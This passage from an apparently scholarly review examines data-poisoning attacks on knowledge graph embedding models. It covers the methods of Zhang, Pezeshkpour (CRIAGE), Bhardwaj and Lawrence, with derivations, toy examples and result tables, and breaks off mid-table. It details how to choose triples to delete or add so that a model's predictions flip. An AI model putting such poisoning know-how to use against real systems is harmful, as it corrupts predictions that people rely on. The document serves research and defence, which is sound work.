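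Zhang and colleagues therefore penalise paths through well-connected entities. Write $n_0$ for the number of facts about the target's entity, $n_1$ for the number about the next entity on the path, and so on. For an edit at the end of a path of $K$ steps, the indirect benefit is

$$\psi = \eta - \lambda \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} n_{k-1} + \max_{1\le k\le K-1} n_{k-1}\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is the ordinary benefit of the edit for the entity it touches. The sum penalises paths that are well connected on the whole. The maximum is there because a single hub, whose many other facts hold its vector still, can block an otherwise good path.

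The experiments don't test whether this penalty works, because they all use $K = 1$. The sum is then empty and there is nothing to take the maximum of. Even extending the formula to count the facts about the target's own entity could not change the ranking, because that number would be the same for every neighbour.

To make up for the loss, Zhang and colleagues raised the budgets to 20 deletions or 60 additions per target on FB15k, and to 5 or 20 on WN18. Over 100 targets, 60 additions each come to 6,000 false facts, or 1.2% of the FB15k training graph. The MRRs were:

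| Graph and model | Clean | Random deletions | Chosen deletions | Random additions | Chosen additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k, TransE | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| FB15k, TransR | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| FB15k, RESCAL | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| WN18, TransE | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| WN18, TransR | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| WN18, RESCAL | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

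Most of the drops from the clean MRR are no bigger than the changes that random edits cause, which go up to 0.05. But in all twelve comparisons, the chosen edits leave a lower MRR than the random ones, by between 0.02 and 0.10. The comparisons share their targets and clean models, so they aren't independent tests, but pure luck seems unlikely to explain such a consistent result. The indirect attack probably works, but its effect is small for the effort it takes.

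### Estimating where the vector will end up

CRIAGE (Completion Robustness and Interpretability via Adversarial Graph Edits), a method by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, directly estimates the effect of retraining after adding or deleting a single triple that shares the target's object.

In DistMult and ConvE, the score of $(s, r, o)$ is the dot product of the object's vector $e_o$ with a vector $z$ computed from the subject and relation. For DistMult, $z = e_s \circ e_r$. The edit $(s', r', o)$ has a corresponding vector $z'$, and the clean model gives the edited triple the probability $\varphi = \sigma(z' \cdot e_o)$.

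CRIAGE assumes that the edit changes only the object's vector, from $e_o$ to $\bar e_o$. The edit involves $o$ directly and affects the target's subject and relation only indirectly. Pezeshkpour and colleagues consider the indirect effect negligible, and estimating it would require third derivatives of the loss, which take too much computation. Under this assumption, the target's score changes by $z\cdot(\bar e_o - e_o)$, so the only unknown is the change in the object's vector.

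Training on the clean graph has stopped at a point where the gradient of the loss with respect to $e_o$ is zero. Adding the triple adds $-\log\varphi$ to the loss, and the gradient of this new term is $-(1-\varphi)z'$. After retraining, the total gradient must be zero again. A first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the gradient as a straight line near the old vector, turns this condition into

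$$0 \approx -(1-\varphi)\,z' + \big(H_o + \varphi(1-\varphi)\,z'z'^{\top}\big)(\bar e_o - e_o)$$

Here $H_o$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss with respect to $e_o$. It measures how firmly the existing facts hold the object's vector in place. Solving for the movement and taking the dot product with $z$ gives the estimated change in the target's score:

$$\Delta f \approx (1-\varphi)\; z^{\top}\big(H_o + \varphi(1-\varphi)\,z'z'^{\top}\big)^{-1} z'$$

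For a deletion, Pezeshkpour and colleagues use the same expression with a minus sign. The matrix has one row for each coordinate of the vectors, so its size does not depend on the graph.

The factor $1-\varphi$ is the main difference from the benefit scores of Zhang and colleagues. If the model is already sure of a fact, $\varphi$ is close to 1 and the fact exerts almost no pull on the vector. Suppose the toy graph contains (Cara, $q$, Ben), which scores 5, and (Eve, $q$, Ben), which scores 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $H_o$ be the identity matrix. For the target (Ana, $r$, Ben), $z$ is (1, 2), while $z'$ is (2, 1) for Cara's fact and (0, 1) for Eve's. The quantities that matter are then:

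| Fact to delete | $z \cdot z'$ | $1-\varphi$ | Estimated fall (CRIAGE) | Benefit (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Cara, $q$, Ben) | 4 | 0.007 | 0.03 | 2 |
| (Eve, $q$, Ben) | 2 | 0.269 | 0.45 | 1 |

The last column applies the deletion formula to Ben's vector, with step size 0.5 and weight 1 as before. The two methods would delete different facts. Cara's fact points in a more useful direction, but under a logistic loss the model already fits it closely, and by the CRIAGE estimate removing it would have little effect. Neither group tested the other's formula.

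The deletion formula appears to have a sign error. The clean Hessian already includes the contribution of the triple the attacker wants to remove, so the correction $\varphi(1-\varphi)z'z'^{\top}$ should be subtracted rather than added. In the example, this would raise the estimate for Eve's fact from 0.45 to 0.67 without changing the order of the two facts. When an object has many facts, the correction is small compared with $H_o$, and its sign makes little difference.

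How good is the estimate? The exact retraining tests on Nations and Kinship, the two tiny graphs, provide an answer. Pezeshkpour and colleagues ranked the candidate edits by their true effect and compared this ranking with the one each method predicted. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Ranking method | Nations, additions | Nations, deletions | Kinship, additions | Kinship, deletions |
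|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the edited triple | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| Gradients, no Hessian | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| CRIAGE | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Influence function, full Hessian | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Influence functions are a general statistical tool for the same job that uses second derivatives with respect to every model parameter. They are slightly more accurate than CRIAGE here, but they ran out of memory when the vectors had more than ten coordinates, even on very small graphs. Ranking by plausibility alone does not work. This is evidence against the idea that a high-scoring fact must have strongly shaped the vector, although the formula of Zhang and colleagues also has a second term. Gradients without a Hessian do fairly well on one graph and badly on the other, so accounting for how strongly the other facts constrain the vector can matter a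 lot.

These tests may overstate CRIAGE's accuracy. An entity appears in an average of 227 training triples in Nations and 77 in Kinship, so a single edit changes its vector very little, and a first-order approximation works best for small changes. In WN18, an entity appears in about seven triples, so one edit can move its vector a long way. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did not compare the estimate with exact retraining on a graph that sparse.

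CRIAGE is mainly a method for multiplicative models because its derivation relies on a score that is linear in the object's vector. With such a score, moving $e_o$ changes the target's score by a dot product, and the gradient of the new loss term is a multiple of $z'$. TransE's score is based on a distance, so its gradient changes direction as the object moves and its second derivatives have extra terms. An appendix to the paper gives a version for TransE, but all the experiments use DistMult and ConvE.

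### From a vector back to a fact

For deletions, the attacker can evaluate the formula for every fact that shares the target's object. Additions have too many candidates to evaluate each one, about 4.5 million subject-relation pairs per target on YAGO3-10. Pezeshkpour and colleagues instead treat $z'$ as a free vector and use gradient steps to find the value that lowers the target's score the most.

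The result is a list of numbers, but the attacker needs a subject and a relation. To convert it, the attacker trains a second network, the inverter, to recover a known subject and relation from their vector $z$. The part that computes $z$ is copied from the victim model and stays fixed, so only the decoder is trained. For DistMult, the decoder is one shared linear layer followed by separate linear layers for the subject and the relation. For ConvE, it begins with a layer that reverses the convolution.

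On pairs from the test sets, the inverter recovered both the subject and the relation in 89.5% of cases for DistMult on WN18 and 98.0% for ConvE on YAGO3-10, with the other two combinations in between. These figures only measure accuracy on vectors produced by real pairs. The optimised $z'$ can lie far from every real pair, and the triple decoded from it may then be much weaker than the optimum.

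### One false fact per target

All the attack experiments in the paper add triples. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested the attack on the target's score, another that raises the score of the false answer the model ranks second, and a combined version that picks whichever of the two has the larger estimated effect. They compared these with random additions and with an "opposite" attack, which skips the estimate and uses the inverter to find the pair whose vector is closest to $-z$.

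The clearest test uses the 100 narrow wins, where Hits@1 starts at 100%. The table shows what remains of it after one addition per target:

| Added triple | DistMult, YAGO3-10 | ConvE, YAGO3-10 | DistMult, WN18 | ConvE, WN18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.6% | 83.0% | 90.4% | 89.7% |
| Opposite | 84.1% | 81.9% | 91.0% | 88.1% |
| CRIAGE, lower the target | 58.0% | 61.5% | 81.2% | 87.6% |
| CRIAGE, raise the runner-up | 50.5% | 57.4% | 74.5% | 79.5% |
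| CRIAGE, larger estimated effect | 49.3% | 54.8% | 72.7% | 78.4% |

For DistMult on YAGO3-10, the best-chosen facts flip 51% of the narrow wins and random facts flip 12%, a difference of about 38 percentage points. For ConvE on WN18, the difference is only 11 points, and lowering the target's score directly works barely better than chance.

Raising the runner-up's score works better than lowering the target's in all four columns. Pezeshkpour and colleagues explain that the graph contains facts that support the true answer but none that support the false one, so the false answer's score is easier to change. This suggests that the attacks of Zhang and colleagues, which change only the target's score, may have done less damage than they could have.

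The effects are smaller over whole test sets. On WN18, the combined attack lowers DistMult's Hits@1 from 93.1% to 77.9% and ConvE's from 93.3% to 79.1%, while random additions leave both above 90%. On YAGO3-10, ConvE falls from 41.2% to 31.9%, compared with 38.4% under random additions. Pezeshkpour and colleagues conclude that models trained on YAGO3-10 are more robust than those trained on WN18. That is right in percentage points, but the YAGO3-10 models had fewer correct answers to lose. DistMult loses 27% of its correct first-ranked answers on YAGO3-10 and 16% on WN18. Predictions on YAGO3-10 are also more fragile than those on WN18 when the correct answer ranked first by only a narrow margin.

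The facts CRIAGE chooses are often absurd. To weaken the prediction that the footballer Quincy Promes was born in Amsterdam, it adds the claim that Gmina Krzeszyce, a Polish district, has the gender Amsterdam. To weaken the prediction that Princess Henriette is the parent of Violante Bavaria, it adds the claim that the Al Jazira football club plays for Violante Bavaria. In most of the examples, the new fact links the object to a relation meant for a different type of entity, so the model starts to treat a city as a gender or a person as a team. Such facts are effective, but a simple check on entity types would reject them.

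Pezeshkpour and colleagues used deletion to explain predictions, by finding the fact whose removal would weaken a prediction most, but did not test it as an attack. On YAGO3-10, the explanations often form recognisable rules, such as inferring a person's child from their spouse's child. They also used the method to look for errors, reasoning that a false fact fits badly with its neighbours and so supports them least. After planting one random false triple beside each of 100 training facts, they retrained DistMult and picked the least influential neighbour of each fact. This was the planted triple 55% of the time when only its subject was random and 42% when its relation was random too, compared with 19.7% for guessing. The test assumes that exactly one neighbour is false, and an attacker's triple, chosen for its influence, would be harder to find this way than a random one.

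CRIAGE has done especially poorly in later comparisons. In *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025) deleted one triple for each of 50 first-ranked predictions of ComplEx on FB15k-237. With triples selected by CRIAGE, 48 predictions stayed in first place, compared with 40 for the method of Zhang and colleagues.

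## How do influence estimates find the triples behind a prediction?

When Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested influence functions, the computation ran out of memory once the vectors had more than ten coordinates. In their 2021 study of instance attribution, Bhardwaj and colleagues got influence functions to work with 200 coordinates by never building the matrix that had used up the memory. They also tested six measures that need much less computation, and against most models some of these did at least as much damage as influence functions.

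Instance attribution methods trace a prediction back to the training examples that contributed most to it. Researchers developed them to explain models of images and text. Each method gives every training triple an influence score, which estimates how much removing that triple would lower the model's score for the target triple. An attacker who can delete one triple deletes the one with the highest influence score.

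### From an optimum to an influence score

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the influence function from statistics to modern machine learning. Their method works out how the model's optimal parameters move when the weight of one training example changes very slightly, then extrapolates to removing the example altogether.

Let $\theta$ be all the vectors in the model and $\mathcal{L}(x, \theta)$ the loss on a training triple $x$, including the negative triples made from it. The clean model has the vectors $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $R(\theta)$ over all $n$ training triples. If $x$ gets an extra weight $w$, training minimises $R(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}(x,\theta)$ instead. Setting $w = -1/n$ cancels the contribution of $x$, which has the same effect as deleting it.

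At the new optimum $\theta_w$, the gradient must again be zero:

$$0 = \nabla R(\theta_w) + w\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(x, \theta_w)$$

Let $\delta = \theta_w - \hat\theta$ be the movement of the vectors. The gradient of $R$ was zero at the old optimum, so after a small movement it is roughly $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $R$. The second term already contains the small factor $w$, so it hardly matters whether one evaluates it at the new vectors or the old ones. Writing $g(x)$ for the gradient of the loss on $x$ at the old vectors gives

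$$0 \approx H\delta + w\,g(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \approx -w\,H^{-1}g(x)$$

Deleting $x$ therefore moves the vectors by about $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g(x)$. The loss on the target triple $t$ changes by the dot product of its own gradient with this movement. Since the factor $1/n$ is the same for every candidate, Bhardwaj and colleagues drop it and define the influence score as

$$I(t, x) = g(t)^{\top} H^{-1} g(x)$$

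A high score means deleting $x$ would raise the loss on the target, making the target look less plausible. The target doesn't have to be in the training graph, because any triple has a loss. CRIAGE uses the same reasoning but lets only the object's vector change.

The two gradients measure whether the target and the training triple pull the vectors in the same direction. The inverse Hessian accounts for how the other facts constrain the vectors, as it does in CRIAGE. When Koh and Liang left the Hessian out for a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, but including it revealed that many were harmful.

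### Inverting a matrix without building it

A DistMult model of FB15k-237 with 200 coordinates per vector has about 3 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 9 trillion entries and take up about 35 terabytes at four bytes each. But the formula uses only the product of the inverse Hessian with one vector, the target's gradient. Bhardwaj and colleagues compute this product once per target and then take its dot product with the gradient of each neighbouring triple.

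They estimate it with an algorithm called LiSSA, which rests on a series expansion. If all the eigenvalues of $H$ lie between 0 and 1, which one can arrange by scaling the loss, then

$$H^{-1} = I + (I-H) + (I-H)^2 + \dots$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. To multiply this by a vector $v$, start with $u_0 = v$ and repeat the step $u_j = v + (I-H)u_{j-1}$. If $H$ were the single number 0.5 and $v$ were 1, the results would be 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching the correct answer of 2. Each step needs only the product of $H$ with a vector, which takes about as long to compute as a gradient. LiSSA saves more time by estimating $H$ at each step from a small sample of the training data, sometimes a single example. The method has since scaled far beyond graphs: *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) reports running LiSSA on language models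 with 7 billion parameters.

The Hessian may also have no inverse. The derivation assumes a convex loss with a single minimum, which KGE models do not have. In DistMult, for example, doubling the first coordinate of every entity vector and dividing the first coordinate of every relation vector by four leaves all the scores unchanged. Unless the training penalises long vectors, the loss is flat along this direction, and the Hessian has an eigenvalue of zero. Training may also stop before it reaches a minimum, and some eigenvalues can then be negative.

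The standard remedy is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H + \lambda I$. This adds $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue, so a large enough $\lambda$ makes them all positive. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) also uses a damped Hessian, and allows for parameters that are not yet optimal. But damping also changes the estimate. When $\lambda$ is much larger than the eigenvalues of $H$, the inverse of the damped Hessian is close to $I/\lambda$, so ranking triples by influence is nearly the same as ranking them by the dot product of their gradients.

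Koh and Liang tested damped estimates on a small convolutional network that had not fully converged and found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual changes in loss. However, they continued training from the existing parameters after removing each example. In the poisoning experiments, the owner retrains from random vectors and may end up at a different minimum, a case the derivation does not cover.

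### Comparing gradients, or just the triples

Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian and compares $g(t)$ with $g(x)$ directly. Bhardwaj and colleagues try three measures: the dot product, the negative Euclidean distance (so that closer means more influential), and cosine similarity. The reasoning is that training on a triple whose gradient resembles the target's moves the model's vectors in a direction that also helps the model predict the target.

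Instance similarity doesn't even need gradients. A scoring function such as DistMult's multiplies three vectors coordinate by coordinate and then adds up the products. If one stops before the addition, the result is a feature vector for the whole triple:

$$h(s,r,o) = e_s \circ e_r \circ e_o$$

ComplEx and ConvE have similar feature vectors. For TransE, the feature vector is the difference $-(e_s + e_r - e_o)$, so two triples are similar if $e_s + e_r$ misses $e_o$ by a similar amount and in a similar direction in both. Bhardwaj and colleagues apply the same three measures to these vectors.

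In the toy graph, the target (Ana, $r$, Ben) has the feature vector (1·1·2, 2·1·1) = (2, 2). Suppose the training graph contains the four facts about Ana and Ben from the earlier examples, plus the reversed triple (Ben, $r$, Ana). To keep the gradients simple, the last column ignores negative triples:

| Training triple | Feature vector | Dot product | Distance | Cosine | Cosine of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
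| (Ben, $r$, Ana) | (2, 2) | 8 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (Cara, $q$, Ben) | (4, 1) | 10 | 2.24 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| (Ana, $q$, Dan) | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| (Ana, $q$, Eve) | (0, 2) | 4 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| (Eve, $q$, Ben) | (0, 1) | 2 | 2.24 | 0.71 | 0.11 |

An attacker who uses cosine similarity or distance to choose a triple deletes (Ben, $r$, Ana). This is a good choice against DistMult, which gives a triple and its reverse the same score, so as long as the reversed triple is in the training graph, the model is in effect training on the target itself.

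The dot product picks (Cara, $q$, Ben) instead because its feature vector is longer, even though it points in a less similar direction. In the gradient column, the cosine for (Ana, $q$, Dan) drops to 0.26. A triple's gradient is zero for every vector the triple doesn't use, so this triple shares only Ana's part of the gradient with the target. The reversed triple uses the same three vectors as the target, and its gradient matches the target's completely.

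### Turning a deletion into an addition

An influence score ranks facts already in the graph, but an attacker who wants to add a triple has millions to choose from. To narrow the choice, Bhardwaj and colleagues find the most influential triple in the target's neighbourhood, keep its relation and the entity it shares with the target, and replace the other entity with the one whose vector is least similar. They measure similarity by cosine for multiplicative models and by Euclidean distance for TransE. The search therefore compares only entities, about 14,500 in FB15k-237, instead of every possible triple.

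In the toy graph, the influential triple (Ben, $r$, Ana) contains both of the target's entities, so the attacker could keep either one and replace the other. If the attacker keeps Ben, they replace Ana with the entity least similar to her. Ana's vector has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with Cara's, 0.89 with Eve's and 0.45 with Dan's, so the attacker adds (Ben, $r$, Dan).

Bhardwaj and colleagues expect the new triple to weaken the influence of the original one. For DistMult, the algebra supports this when the replacement entity's vector points in nearly the opposite direction to the original's. An entity with the vector (−1, −2), opposite to Ana's, would pull Ben's vector along (−1, −2), lowering the target's score by 5 per unit of step size. Dan's vector is less similar to Ana's than the others are, but not opposite to it. Training on (Ben, $r$, Dan) would pull Ben's vector along (1, 0),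 which slightly raises the target's score. The method can't detect such cases because it never estimates the effect of the triple it adds.

### One deletion against four models

The experiment covers DistMult, ComplEx, ConvE and TransE on WN18RR and FB15k-237. Bhardwaj and colleagues made one edit beside each of 100 first-ranked targets per model, or 15 for TransE on WN18RR. The comparison includes random edits, the direct attack of Zhang and colleagues, CRIAGE, and Gradient Rollback, a method from Lawrence, Sztyler and Niepert (2020), in *Explaining Neural Matrix Factorization with Gradient Rollback*. After one deletion per target on WN18RR, the MRR fell from 1.00 to:

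| Deletion on WN18RR | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, beside the target | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Direct attack | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| CRIAGE | 0.73 | – | failed | – |
| Gradient Rollback | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Features, dot product | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Features, distance | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Features, cosine | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
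| Gradients, dot product | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Gradients, distance | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Gradients, cosine | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Influence function | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

Deleting one well-chosen triple per target is enough to make DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE lose most of the target predictions. When the triples are chosen by cosine similarity, DistMult's Hits@1 falls from 100% to 16%, whereas deleting random triples neighbouring the target lowers it only to 82%. The toy example suggests that this is partly because WN18RR contains a relation that holds in both directions. For some targets, the graph therefore also contains the reverse triple, and deleting it removes the model's best evidence for the target.

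Influence functions and the dot product of gradients give almost identical results throughout the table. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that an attacker can do without the Hessian. That is sound practical advice, but the Hessian may still carry useful information, because heavy damping would produce the same agreement. They did not check the scores by removing single triples and retraining, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues had done on two tiny graphs.

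The influence function is much slower than the alternatives. It took 79 minutes to choose deletions for 100 DistMult targets on FB15k-237, or roughly one pass over the training data per target. The cosine of gradients took 141 seconds, CRIAGE took 75 seconds, and the cosine of feature vectors took 0.15 seconds.

On FB15k-237, there is much less difference between the methods:

| Deletion on FB15k-237 | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
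|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, beside the target | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Direct attack | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| CRIAGE | 0.62 | – | failed | – |
| Gradient Rollback | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Features, distance | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Features, cosine | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Gradients, cosine | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Influence function | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

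The best methods do only 0.08 to 0.10 more damage than random deletions. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to the density of the graph, because several facts probably support each prediction and removing one leaves the others in place. The better methods differ by only a few hundredths on FB15k-237, which is too little to rank them from one reported result per setting.

### Where similarity fails, and why

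Bhardwaj and colleagues describe their attacks as consistently better than random edits, apart from additions against TransE on WN18RR, but their tables contain more exceptions. Against ConvE on WN18RR, deletions chosen by any of the three measures based on feature vectors leave a higher MRR than random deletions, while deletions chosen by gradients lower it to between 0.17 and 0.25. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that ConvE's features are less informative because its network is deeper. But on FB15k-237, feature distance is the most effective measure against ConvE, so depth can't be the whole explanation.

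The training procedure suggests another reason. The models learn from each triple twice, once by predicting the object from the subject and relation and once by predicting the subject from the object and relation, using the same relation vector. If ConvE feeds both pairs through the same convolution, then (Ana, $r$, Ben) and (Ben, $r$, Ana) produce the same two prediction tasks and the same gradients. Their feature vectors still differ, because the convolution treats Ana and Ben differently depending on which is the input. Comparing gradients would then find a reversed triple that comparing features could miss.

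The dot product of feature vectors does no better than random deletion against any of the three multiplicative models on WN18RR. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute this to its preference for long vectors, as in the toy example. The same preference may explain why the direct attack does poorly against DistMult, because with a weight of 1 the attack's deletion formula is also a dot product with no correction for length. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead argue that the formula suits additive models such as TransE because it subtracts one score from another. The dot product of gradients works even though it doesn't correct for length either. This is probably in part because the gradient of the loss shrinks when the model already fits a triple well, which reduces the estimated influence of triples with long vectors and high scores.

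CRIAGE failed on ConvE because the Hessian for the object's vector had no inverse, and Bhardwaj and colleagues did not apply it to ComplEx or TransE. CRIAGE's derivation assumes a logistic loss, but they had trained their models with a different one. To make the comparison fairer, they retrained DistMult with a logistic loss and repeated the deletions on WN18RR. The deletions chosen by CRIAGE then lowered the MRR to 0.67, and those chosen by cosine similarity lowered it to 0.12.

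Additions are much weaker than deletions. The MRRs after one addition per target on WN18RR were:

| Addition on WN18RR | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, beside the target | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Direct attack | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Features, cosine | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Gradients, distance | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Influence function | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

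Against the multiplicative models, the best additions lower the MRR by about 0.1 more than random ones. CRIAGE's additions leave DistMult's MRR at 0.98, almost the same as random additions do. This effect is much weaker than Pezeshkpour and colleagues reported, but their clearest test used predictions that ranked first by the narrowest margins. On FB15k-237, even the best of the seven measures lowers the MRR by only 0.03 to 0.06 more than random additions beside the target, depending on the model.

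Bhardwaj and colleagues think the direct attack's additions are weak because it examines only a random sample of the possible triples. But when they tried samples of 5% and 20%, the MRR for the multiplicative models differed by no more than 0.02, so the sampling is unlikely to be the main problem.

Random additions beat every deliberate method only for TransE on WN18RR. Most of the targets here belong to hierarchies, such as "has part", and for 13 of the 15 targets, cosine selects a triple with the same relation. Suppose the target is that an engine has a piston, and the influential triple is that a car has an engine. Deleting the second fact removes the engine's place in the hierarchy. Replacing the car with a dissimilar entity, such as a cathedral, produces a false fact, but one in which the engine is still part of something. Bhardwaj and colleagues think that TransE can use this structure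 to keep scoring the target correctly. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the 15 targets provide only 30 rankings. Of these, 25 stayed in first place after the cosine additions and 17 after the random ones.

### Rolling back the training

Gradient Rollback estimates influence from a record of training instead of from the finished model. Whenever a training triple changes the vectors of its subject, relation and object, the method adds the changes to a running total for that triple. To estimate the triple's influence on a target, the method subtracts this total from the vectors that the two triples share and scores the target again. Suppose (Ana, $q$, Dan) moved Ana's vector by a total of (0.4, 0) during training. Subtracting this changes her vector from (1, 2) to (0.6, 2), and the score of (Ana, $r$, Ben) falls from 4 to 3.2, so the estimated influence is 0.8.

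The method requires no Hessian, but it stores three vectors of changes for every training triple. For FB15k-237, which has 272,115 training triples and fewer than 15,000 entities and relations, this extra memory is about 55 times the size of the model, although Lawrence and colleagues describe it as about the same size as the model.

Lawrence and colleagues also prove that the expected error of Gradient Rollback is smaller than a known bound on how much a model's output can change when one example is missing from its training data. This doesn't establish that the method is substantially better than assuming that deleting a triple has no effect. The error of that assumption is the change itself, so the same bound covers it too.

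Their experiments were more encouraging, at least on a small graph. On Nations, with DistMult and a logistic loss, deleting the most influential triple changed the model's top answer in 27% of cases, compared with 16% for CRIAGE and 3% for random deletions. On FB15k-237, where they used a different loss, the advantage almost disappeared for single deletions:

| Triples deleted on FB15k-237 | DistMult, random | DistMult, Gradient Rollback | ComplEx, random | ComplEx, Gradient Rollback |
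|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 38% | 69% | 65% |
| 10 | 45% | 58% | 70% | 81% |
| All with positive influence | 59% | 85% | 79% | 91% |

The figures show how often the top answer changed. In the last row, the method and the random baseline deleted the same number of triples, an average of about 2,900 per prediction. The method's advantage over random deletion is larger with ten deletions than with one, which fits the idea that a group of facts supports each prediction on this graph.

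In the comparison by Bhardwaj and colleagues, Gradient Rollback did no better than random deletion beside the target in seven of the eight combinations of model and graph. They suggest two reasons. The first is that the method adds up a triple's updates over the whole of training without considering the target. This is only partly true, because the method scores the target again after rolling back those updates. The second reason is more convincing. The method has to separate the effects of individual triples, which is harder when the model trains on batches than when it trains on one triple at a time. When several triples change Ana's vector in the same step, some of the changes recorded for one triple may have been caused by another.

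Gradient Rollback also ignores how the remaining facts would compensate. If (Ana, $q$, Dan) had never been in the graph, Ana's other facts might have moved her vector to much the same place. The Hessian approximately accounts for this compensation, but subtracting past updates does not.

### The same deletion as an explanation

Influence functions have been used both to explain predictions and to attack models from the start. Koh and Liang used them to find the training images behind a dog-or-fish classifier's predictions, and then to alter training images so that the classifier made mistakes. For 57% of the test images that the model had classified correctly, a change to a single training image, invisible to the eye, was enough to flip the prediction.

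Lonardi and colleagues define a necessary explanation of a knowledge graph prediction as the smallest set of training triples whose removal, followed by retraining, worsens the prediction's rank the most. An attacker choosing deletions looks for almost the same thing. The main difference is that the attacker has a fixed budget, while someone who wants an explanation must balance its effect against its length. If deleting one triple moves a prediction from first place to 16th, and deleting two moves it to 31st, neither explanation is simply better. Lonardi and colleagues list the attack of Bhardwaj and colleagues as an explanation method with a fixed length of one. *From Latent to Lucid* (2024) also treats the triples selected by a poisoning attack as explanations, and compares them with those of its own method.

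*Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2022) introduced Kelpie, which looks for combinations of facts. To explain why a model predicts (Ana, $r$, Ben), Kelpie first collects the facts about Ana and keeps the 10, 20 or 30 whose other entity is closest to Ben in the graph. It then tests deletions by partial retraining, in which only the vectors around Ana can change. If no single fact has a large enough effect, it tries pairs, then larger sets of up to four. Kelpie also produces sufficient explanations, which are facts that lead the model to the same answer when copied to other entities.

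The initial filter makes the search manageable, but it can discard an influential fact whose other entity lies far from Ben. Barile, d’Amato and Fanizzi (2024) mention problems with this filtering among Kelpie's known weaknesses. Kelpie's published results appear solid, since Kondylakis repeated the experiments in *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2022 Paper* and obtained similar figures.

Lonardi and colleagues tested Kelpie on the same 50 first-ranked ComplEx predictions on FB15k-237 that they used for CRIAGE and the method of Zhang and colleagues. Kelpie displaced 14 of the 50 from first place, with an average of 3.9 deletions per prediction. Limited to one deletion, it displaced 11, compared with 10 for the method of Zhang and colleagues. This suggests that partial retraining is hardly better than a gradient formula at choosing a single fact, and that Kelpie's advantage comes from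 deleting several. The result is tentative because the experiment covered only 50 predictions and had no random baseline. The experiment also did not include the similarity measures of Bhardwaj and colleagues, and its figures cannot be compared with those from the 2021 experiment, because random deletions there displaced about half of ComplEx's first-ranked answers on the same graph.

An edit that changes a prediction shows what the model's output depends on, which may be unrelated to why the predicted fact is true. In an example from Lonardi and colleagues, adding an interaction between two drugs to the training graph raises the score of a predicted treatment. The higher score does not mean that the treatment works better, which only laboratory experiments can test. An attacker does not need such experiments, because the attack only has to change the model's prediction.

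## How do symmetry, inversion and composition help an attacker?

Additions did little damage in the attribution study, where even the most effective single addition per target left DistMult's MRR on WN18RR at 0.89. Bhardwaj and colleagues did much more damage with additions in their August 2021 study of inference patterns. Their attacker picks a decoy triple and adds facts from which the model will infer it, so that the decoy ranks above the target.

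In the toy graph, the target (Ana, $r$, Ben) scores 4 and the decoy (Ana, $r$, Cara) scores 3. DistMult gives a triple and its reverse the same score, so training on an added triple (Cara, $r$, Ana) also raises the decoy's score. The gradient of this score with respect to Cara's vector is the element-wise product of the vectors for $r$ and Ana, which is (1, 2). If the other vectors stay fixed, one step of size 0.5 along this gradient moves Cara from (1, 1) to (1.5, 2) and raises the decoy's score to 1·1.5 + 2·2 = 5.5, so Cara ranks above Ben.

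In real training, Ana's vector would move too. The same step would take it from (1, 2) to (1.5, 2.5). The decoy would then score 7.25 and the target 5.5, so the target would lose first place even though its own score had risen.

### Rules that a model follows without knowing them

The reversed triple exploits symmetry. Bhardwaj and colleagues use this pattern and two others, which they write as if-then rules:

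| Pattern | Rule | Edits that support the decoy $(s, r, o')$ |
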